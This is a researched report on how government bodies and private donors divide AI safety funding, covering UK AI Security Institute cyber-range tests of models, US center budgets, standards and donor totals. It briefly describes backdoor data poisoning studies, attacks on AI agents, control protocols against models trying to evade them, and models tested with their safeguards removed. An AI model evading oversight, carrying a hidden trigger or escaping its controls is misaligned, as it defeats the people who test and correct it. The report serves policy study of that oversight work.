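# How governments and philanthropy divide the funding of AI safety work

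## What governments and donors pay for in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These harms range from criminals using a model to plan a cyber-attack to developers losing control of their systems. AI companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety. Most of the others depend on governments or private donors, and the donors began funding the field first. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history posted on the forum LessWrong, shows almost no money before 2014 and then several years in which a single foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), dominated the field's funding.

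Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, trace governments' entry into AI safety to April 2023, when Britain set up a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute that November. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate.

### The work itself

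In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. Kore and Dhawan describe four kinds of test. Automated assessments measure what a model can do across large sets of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce something harmful. Human uplift evaluations measure how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it, and agent evaluations test systems that act with some autonomy. None of these tests certifies a model as safe, and the British institute does not claim that they do. Kore and Dhawan also relay a complaint from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that a developer can train a model on the test questions and that a small change to a product can make earlier results irrelevant.

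National security evaluation uses much the same methods on a shorter list of dangers, chiefly chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Governments are an obvious choice for this work because some of what testers need to know about weapons is secret. Standards are agreed documents that can define terms or specify how a company manages its processes, how to measure a property of a model, how well a product must perform, or how systems connect.

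Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. In related work, Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs safety protocols meant to hold even if the model actively tries to get around them. Field-building is spending that brings people into AI safety through courses, fellowships, conferences and grants for career changers.

The remaining two activities, advocacy and independent policy work, are easy to confuse. Mason (2022), in *Government-Nonprofit Relationships*, defines advocacy as "speaking or acting on the behalf of others", which includes lobbying for a law, testimony, public campaigns and seats on official committees. Independent policy work is research on what governments could do, from organizations outside both government and the AI companies. A think tank does policy work when it studies whether AI chips could carry built-in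 security controls, and advocacy when it asks Congress to require them. Many organizations do both.

### A description with no obvious author

People commonly say that governments pay for pre-deployment testing, national security evaluation and standards, while donors pay for alignment research, field-building, advocacy and independent policy work. They seem to assemble this description from partial accounts rather than take it from a particular scholar.

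*A genealogy of AI safety* comes closest to covering the whole field. Its events, sorted by type of actor, show government bodies and policy institutes leaning toward governance and infrastructure, while researchers and companies lean toward technical safety. But it counts events rather than money, and the counts partly reflect how hard the compiler looked, according to a caveat in the dataset. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe philanthropy aimed at extreme AI risks as unusually focused on technical problems, particularly alignment. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that most government institutes prioritize model evaluations, standards and international coordination. Together, these two accounts roughly match the common description of how governments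 and donors divide the work.

Donors have paid for some of the benchmarks that governments use to test AI models, so the division between the two kinds of funder is not entirely neat. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, sorts the foundation's past grants under visibility, safeguards and capacity. The safeguards and capacity grants roughly fit the donor side of the division: they funded Redwood's research, think-tank studies of chip security, scholarships, and courses that have trained more than 4,500 people. The visibility grants, however, include funding for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks built at Stanford University, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Testers now use both before models are released, and Coefficient Giving describes them as benchmarks that national institutes have adopted.

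Governments also fund fundamental safety research. The Centre for Future Generations lists it among the activities of both the British and the American institute. The UK AI Security Institute gives outsiders grants for alignment research through a pooled fund, which stood at £27 million in February 2026. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, a program that offers universities about $1.5 million per one-year award for work on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. The split between public and private funding can therefore hold only as a claim about where most of each goes, not as a rule about who does what.

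### The funders

Many of the donors have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Campos and Schiff date the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and describe how the movement merged with an older online community that was already worried about superintelligent machines. Among the large funders, Coefficient Giving has the clearest roots in the movement. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who still supply most of its money. The Long-Term Future Fund has even clearer roots, since it began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. Longview Philanthropy,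 which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, is usually grouped with these funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor whose stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. It is debatable whether he counts as an effective altruist. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the fund's main round recommended, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to funders and their giving. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders share the same evaluators, also draws on both men's money. Counting each donor on a list separately therefore overstates the number of independent sources of money.

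Two large funders are outside the movement. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google head Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, funds mainly academic research. Manifund describes its wider AI portfolio as aimed more at beneficial uses and faster progress than at safety. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba runs its "AI resilience" program, which covers biological and cyber defenses, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has a problem that most other funders don't, because its wealth rises and falls with the value of a company whose models safety researchers are supposed to criticize.

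Some donors limit their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish organization with more than a dozen backers, refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it would by default give away any stake it acquires in for-profit AI companies, to keep its policy grants free of a financial interest.

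The two most important government bodies funding AI safety work are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI, which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards for industry. Research agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation also fund safety research, as a small part of much larger budgets.

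### How much money

Coefficient Giving's own totals, published in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), cover technical safety, security and field-building. The table lists them alongside Manifund's figures for the other donors, as of November 1, 2026, and figures for the two institutes from around the time they were founded.

| Funder | Past figure | Expected for 2026 | Kind of figure |
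|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M (2024); $351M (2025) | over $1B | Its own totals of grants committed; 2026 is a projection made in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 (2025) | $250M | Estimate; the foundation had published no list of these grants by November 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M (2025) | $200M | Staff member's figure for 2025; a target from hiring material since withdrawn for 2026 |
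| Macroscopic | $30M (2025) | $100M | 2026 is an upper limit and includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | none given | $100M | Year-end target from an August 2026 job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (2025) | $64M | Annual totals; 2026 covers the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 (2025) | $45M | Forecast for a first round, paid for by other funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M (2025) | $40M | Estimates |
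| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (2025) | $20M | Announced program for 2025; estimate for 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 (2025) | $11M | Running totals, stretched to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | none given | about $10M | One year's share of a €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M (2025) | $8M | Donations on record, stretched to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (2025) | $4M | Recorded grants of its predecessor for 2025; expectation for 2026 |
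| UK AI Security Institute | over £100M (reported 2024) | none given | Initial public investment, from Centre for Future Generations |
| US institute | $10M (2024/25) | none given | Annual public funding, from Centre for Future Generations |

Donors' figures and institutes' figures measure different things. A foundation that promises three years of support counts the whole sum in the year it makes the promise, while an institute's annual budget is what it can spend that year. This has a large effect on annual totals. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Coefficient Giving also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

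Even figures for a single funder vary by source. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $409 million, while the foundation itself reports $351 million. Manifund estimated its figure from public grants by adding $324.3 million from the foundation's AI fund to $85 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The estimate includes grants outside the foundation's three categories and misses grants that never reached the public database, so neither figure is a subset of the other. Manifund's estimate also depends on when the grants are counted. The second fund's 2025 total fell by $12 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, apparently because someone re-dated or reclassified old grants.

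Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to roughly $566 million, about 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Its figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to a little over half. Both totals count some dollars twice because donors give to each other's funds, and the 2026 total also relies on targets that may not be met. Still, the growth is far too large for double counting to explain.

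Governments may have spent more than philanthropy on AI safety for a while after they set up the first institutes, but Coefficient Giving's own figures indicate that they have not kept that lead. *A genealogy of AI safety* makes the popular claim that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". Its funding chart counts only itemized grants and omits donors' annual totals to avoid double counting, which gives about $335 million for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone reports commitments of $519 million for 2024 and 2025. The dataset also classifies Britain's original taskforce as field-building, which is usually described as donors' work, so the division between government and donor funding depends a good deal on how spending is classified.

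More donor money may be coming. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, refers to dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. That figure is only what these donors hope to give, and the post was written to recruit staff. Elsewhere, however, Coefficient Giving calls the size and timing of the new money unclear. It says staff time is the main limit on its own work.

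### Institutes in other countries

The British and American institutes do fairly typical work, though Britain's spending is unusual. The comparison here comes from a 2024 brief by the Centre for Future Generations, and budgets have surely changed since. Japan's institute was working on how to design and carry out evaluations, on possible standards and on international coordination. Singapore had given the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre, which had a S$50 million setup grant from 2022. The centre tested models, studied safer ways to build them, and looked for ways to show people when content was machine-made. Canada had budgeted C$50 million over five years for an institute but had announced little about its plans. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models for "systemic risk" and drafts codes of practice, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, and the brief argues that it is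 not really an AI safety institute. An institute that can punish a company has less need of the company's goodwill, but it may also find the company less forthcoming. The British and American institutes offer little evidence about how that arrangement works.

### Three ways for nonprofits and governments to relate

Dennis Young, a scholar of nonprofit organizations, described three relations between nonprofits and government in a chapter for a volume edited by Boris and Steuerle, and later applied the scheme to the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan. *Government and the Nonprofit Sector in Latin America* (Appe and Layton, 2016) summarizes the three relations. In a supplementary relation, nonprofits meet demand for public goods that government has left unmet. In a complementary relation, they work as government's partners and deliver public services, often with public funds. In an adversarial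 relation, they press government to change its policies and to answer to the public.

Economists use "complementary" differently from Young. They call one kind of spending a complement to another when it raises the other's value, which a donor can do without any partnership. For example, a foundation that pays for a good cybersecurity benchmark makes a government's testing budget more useful even if the two have never been in contact. In Young's terms, their relation could still be supplementary.

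People commonly describe AI safety funding as donors covering what the state neglects, which is a supplementary relation. A complementary relation would involve joint programs or public contracts for nonprofit testers. An adversarial one would involve donor-funded groups campaigning for laws that a government does not want. Young concluded that all three relations exist at once, that their balance shifts over time, and that the complementary one predominated in the four countries he studied.

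He also offered hypotheses about when each relation becomes prominent, and two of them apply directly to AI. He expected the supplementary relation to grow when the private economy is booming and government is slow to respond, which fits a period when private wealth is growing quickly and legislation is lagging. He also expected governments to turn against nonprofits and impose new rules on them when private initiatives raise worries about undue private influence. A single foundation giving a billion dollars a year might raise such worries.

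Appe and Layton report that critics of the scheme add a fourth relation, co-optation, in which a government undermines a nonprofit's independence and uses it for political ends. In AI safety, private money in a public program can also put the government's independence at risk. In Young's partnerships, the state usually pays and the nonprofit does the work, but the British alignment fund takes money from private donors and from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

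## How the UK institute tests models before release

Pre-deployment testing is the job people most readily assign to governments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) stated in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. That spring the institute twice tested the American company Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview for its ability to carry out cyber-attacks. It published both sets of results, which together give a fairly full picture of what the British government gets for its money.

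### Getting the model

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Instead, it has access agreements, which DSIT says cover the major developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as relying on the goodwill of the leading AI companies and argues that its early access has been under threat. The institute says its work with companies gives it a privileged view of how they develop models, as well as access to the models themselves.

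Testers don't always receive the version of a model that the public later uses. For the results it published in May, the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved copy) of Mythos Preview than it had for April. A company may also hand over a model without its usual protections. The institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, stressed that the tested models lacked the barriers against cyber-attacks found in public ones, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. A test without those barriers measures what a criminal could do after getting around them. Another part of the institute studies how hard they are to get around.

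### The attack on a simulated company

The institute gave Mythos Preview two kinds of cyber test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate for the model on expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete challenges at that level.

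Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, and steal credentials and use them to move from machine to machine. It also has to reverse-engineer software, which means working out how a finished program functions. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and a model that never reaches the database still gets credit for the milestones it passed. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole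 attack.

In the original evaluation of this range, each model worked in a loop of reasoning about what to do, issuing a command and reading the result. It had Kali Linux, an operating system with standard hacking tools, and additional cyber software. An attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is more than a model can process at once, so the software running the loop condensed the record of earlier steps during the attempt.

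In the April results, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The institute warned against reading much into that failure because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so the result doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial part.

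The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so its successes measure its ability to attack rather than its inclination to. The ranges had no human defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

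In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. The difference between the two checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If they were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence, since the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before.

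The institute pointed out that a model's abilities can jump between versions without a new release. This complicates pre-deployment testing in general. If the April results had certified Mythos Preview as safe, that certification would have been out of date within weeks.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. The institute tracks progress with a set of shorter tasks, each rated by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because the set contains only six tasks rated at eight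 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

TRT Haber reports that in the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50 in tokens. The testers had planned to use that test for several months. A government that wants to keep testing models therefore has to keep paying people to invent harder tests, because a single grant to build a good benchmark won't be enough for long.

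### What the developer and the public learn

The institute advises companies as well as scoring their models. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute measures capabilities with developers and recommends mitigations (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most of that advice stays private. The published evaluation of Mythos Preview, for example, contains success rates, caveats and advice for organizations on defending their networks, such as installing security updates and keeping good logs, but no recommendations to Anthropic.

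Developers publish some of the institute's findings in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its later models Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) The cards are decent evidence that companies take the institute's work seriously enough to publish it. But each company writes its own card, and outsiders can't see which findings it left out.

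The public usually learns of the results too late to influence a release. The institute published its April results on Mythos Preview after Anthropic had announced the model. It published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI released the model, though it had shared them with the prime minister a little earlier. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access. OpenAI may have strengthened those protections because of the institute's tests or planned to do so anyway.

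The institute can't delay a release, so a developer may ignore all of this. Westminster Brief recorded an exchange in Parliament in which one member asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through the institute was insufficient given the scale of the risks. The minister answered that existing rules cover AI "at the point of use" and also cited new powers over chatbots. Rules about use mostly take effect once people have a system, so they give the institute little to enforce beforehand.

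*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary" against AI-enabled attacks. In the same speech he urged companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control, though he could do little more than urge them.

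### What a donor-funded group could match

People argue that a state should do this testing because it has staff with security clearances, classified information about threats, ties to the security services, and good standing with developers. Some of these reasons are more convincing than others.

The government decides who gets security clearances, so a nonprofit can't clear its own staff. In June 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its policy and operations teams included people from the national security community. The institute's description of itself doesn't include how many staff have clearance, so it is hard to judge how much of its testing depends on them.

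Testers may need secret knowledge to assess biological weapons risks, but nothing in the published description of The Last Ones, a cyber range, requires it. A nonprofit with good security engineers could build a similar range and run it with the same hacking tools.

A government can also bring outsiders into sensitive work. The UK government set up a laboratory for AI security research in 2024 with an initial £8 million. Its partners included GCHQ, the NCSC, the defense ministry's science laboratory, the institute, two universities and a consultancy, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. A donor-funded group could in principle be included too, but the government would set the terms of its access, which might reduce its independence.

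The institute's tie to the NCSC is harder for a nonprofit to copy. The institute measures what models can do, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, turns the findings into official advice for British organizations. After the Astra results, the NCSC told them to reassess their defenses urgently, disconnect any system that didn't need the internet and take old systems offline. A nonprofit could publish the same advice, but fewer businesses would probably act on it. The institute also has a route to the top of government through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is the prime minister's AI adviser. Donors can pay for a think tank's meetings with officials, but they can't buy it such a position.

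Good standing with developers matters most for getting hold of an unreleased model, and of the four, it depends least on being part of government. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told the House of Lords that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". In 2024, some AI companies told researchers at the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. These are anecdotes, and ministers like to praise their own institutions. Still, if quality wins access, a good nonprofit can get it too. METR, a research nonprofit, has also measured Mythos Preview.

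A state has one advantage over a nonprofit in testing models that has little to do with the quality of the tests. A company that refuses to work with a government's testers gives that government a reason to legislate, whereas refusing a nonprofit risks mainly bad publicity. Narayan's promise to legislate may therefore encourage companies to cooperate even if no bill follows. But the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, so it can't threaten them too freely.

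Outsiders without access to a model must rely on what companies and official testers publish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* tried to judge Anthropic's claims about the Mythos models by compiling all the public evidence its researchers could find. Epoch AI has plenty of donor money to pay for analysts and computing, but that funding doesn't oblige anyone to share an unreleased model.

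In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). On The Last Ones, models kept improving as they were given more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. A large donor could afford such tests, but a small nonprofit might settle for cheaper ones and underestimate the danger.

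### Budget and staff

The best official figures for the institute's budget come from a plan that DSIT (2025) published in October. It allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years "to maintain current operations". That is a cut of 9 percent before inflation. DSIT warned that actual spending could differ from the plan. In June 2026 the institute's website still advertised £66 million a year.

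A year later the government changed course and announced an additional £120 million for the institute ahead of its October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in the budget, Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports. Neither report gives the period the money covers. If the government spread it evenly over the last three years of the existing plan, the institute would have £100 million a year. The same budget put £40 million into a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

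The institute has more than 100 technical employees, according to the DSIT annual report. Its total headcount must be higher because it also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

In press comparisons with the US center, CAISI, the funding ratio depends on which year's British money and which part of the American money the writer counts. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, with more than three times the staff. It counts about $15 million for CAISI: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. IFP, a Washington think tank, also uses $15 million. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. Using the planned £60 million instead,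 and leaving the loan out of the American figure, gives a ratio of about eight. Both comparisons are fair if the writer explains them, but both leave out the extra £120 million.

The institute's £66 million is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving, the largest private donor, committed in 2025, although Coefficient Giving spreads its money over many organizations.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it more precisely in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That October, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. The move should bring the institute closer to the prime minister, which would strengthen the political advantage that donors can't match.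 It may also expose the institute more to a change of prime minister.

### How much of the work is testing

The institute calls itself a research organization, and its research covers much more than the tests that make the news. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. He explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle (2025)). Its research areas are broader than that list.

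In June 2026 the institute gave seven examples of its research areas. Its work on cyber misuse, safeguards in AI products, autonomy and human influence is close to testing, because it mainly measures what models can do or how well their protections hold. Its research on alignment and control also looks for remedies, and its research on societal resilience concerns how a country can cope as AI spreads through important sectors. The common description of how funding is divided would leave at least alignment to donors, but the institute works on it and has also funded it through grants to outsiders. However, a team of the institute's own alignment researchers has left.

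The UK AI Security Institute's publications are similarly mixed. Of five consecutive posts on its blog in May and June 2026, one was the May post with the new Mythos Preview results. The others were a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, an agreement with the Australian institute, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, and a release of some of the UK institute's evaluation software. Five posts are too few for a reliable percentage, and the blog may favor research because the institute can't publish everything it finds in a company's unreleased model.

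The institute also runs large studies that go beyond testing individual products. By June 2026 it had completed one on backdoor data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that a hidden trigger later makes the model misbehave. It had also run what Narayan called the largest study to date of attacks on AI agents, which identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. Its research on persuasion is even further from product testing. In large-scale experiments published in *Science*, its researchers examined what makes conversational AI persuasive. The findings apply to a whole class of systems, and a company can't resolve the problems they raise with a patch before a release.

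Some of the institute's testing doesn't need a company's cooperation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A donor-funded group with enough computing power and a good set of tests could have done the same study without asking permission.

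The official budget plan has a single line for the whole institute, so it doesn't separate spending on testing from spending on research. Any split would be somewhat artificial, because the institute needs research to invent new tests and uses the tests as data for its research. It has also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. British public spending complements the money these nonprofits get from donors, because a grant goes further when they don't have to build the tools themselves.

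## National security tests and standards at the US center

The US center tests models for many of the same dangers as its British counterpart, with much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also works on standards, so it nominally does everything that the common description assigns to governments.

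By October 2026 the center had changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence".

### Access to unreleased models

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing their models before and after release, as well as other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. As in Britain, companies take part voluntarily.

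By the May announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. Congress had given it about $26 million by then, counting seven months of fiscal 2026. Even if the center had spent all of that on evaluations, the average cost would have been less than $650,000. However, NIST gave only the total number of evaluations, and a round of automated questions costs far less than weeks of expert work.

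Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. These models refuse very little, so anyone who stole one could misuse it. That risk gives developers a reason to prefer a tester with government security, though a rich nonprofit could also build secure facilities.

The center also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. Evaluators from these agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Their own agencies probably pay them, in which case the center's budget understates what the government spends on testing.

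Some tests can take place in classified settings, and donors can't pay for a private version of this work. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that tests will take place in such settings, but NIST's own announcement says only that they can. Secrecy matters most for weapons, because a question detailed enough to test whether a model could help build one may itself contain secrets.

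Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

### How voluntary standards work

NIST doesn't regulate AI, and nobody has to follow the documents it publishes. Most are guidelines that set out terms, methods or good practice for organizations, though people call many of them standards. A guideline can still become hard to avoid if large customers insist on it or a law refers to it.

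Formal technical standards mostly come from private standards bodies, where companies, academics and officials negotiate a text until they broadly agree. NIST staff join these negotiations and contribute measurement methods. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* calls the international system the agency supports "private sector-led". When NIST writes its own guidelines, it usually consults outside experts, publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text. The center has asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Shared practices would help because testers can raise a model's score just by letting it use more tokens, as the British institute found.

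The center also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative so that AI agents from different companies can work together and organizations can adopt agents securely. Only the security goal is AI safety work in a strict sense, because compatibility mainly helps companies sell agents.

In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test after making a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the traveler's card details to the wrong website. To catch the mistake, testers have to check every step the agent took.

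In March 2026 the center began working with two outside bodies on how to evaluate AI systems. OpenMined, a nonprofit, is helping it find ways to keep data confidential during evaluations, which could be useful when a developer wants to protect its model and a tester wants to protect its questions. The other is the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying. If the agency wrote the resulting tests into its contracts, testing that is now voluntary would be required for those sales.

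### A chemistry benchmark from a company

In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, its first benchmark made with the center. It covers dual-use chemistry, which is chemical knowledge that people can use for good or harm. Its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, are realistic and ambiguous, whereas older benchmarks mostly use openly harmful requests. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

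FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They generally got about 50 percent of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when a model recognized a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

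These are the company's own figures, and a correct benchmark answer doesn't establish that a novice could make anything dangerous in a laboratory. The refusal results are still a useful warning to developers, because a model that detects a risk but doesn't act on it needs a different fix from one that doesn't detect it.

Scale and the center work together under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but bars it from paying its private partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that any policy decisions based on the results would be up to the government. He also said that Scale could "build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale sells testing services to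 governments and companies, so this claim is partly a sales pitch.

Donors paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, so writing a benchmark doesn't require public money. A company did similar work for the government on DualChem. Officials may still be needed to decide which questions close to secret information belong in a benchmark.

### The budget and the people it can hire

For fiscal 2026, lawmakers told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of it on the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The center had no guaranteed minimum, so NIST could have given it less than $10 million. Lawmakers also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, so some of this small budget goes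 to tracking foreign competitors.

The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, $16 million more than what NIST says is an $11 million base. (*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, probably because it counts an inflation adjustment twice.) The $16 million was the only program increase in a request that would cut NIST's total funding by more than half, mostly by ending one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen.

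The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in cyber-attacks. Only one of them has "standards" in its title, although NIST has other AI staff who can work on standards. Pay and benefits would take just under a third of the new money in 2027, and most of the rest would go to contracts, services and equipment.

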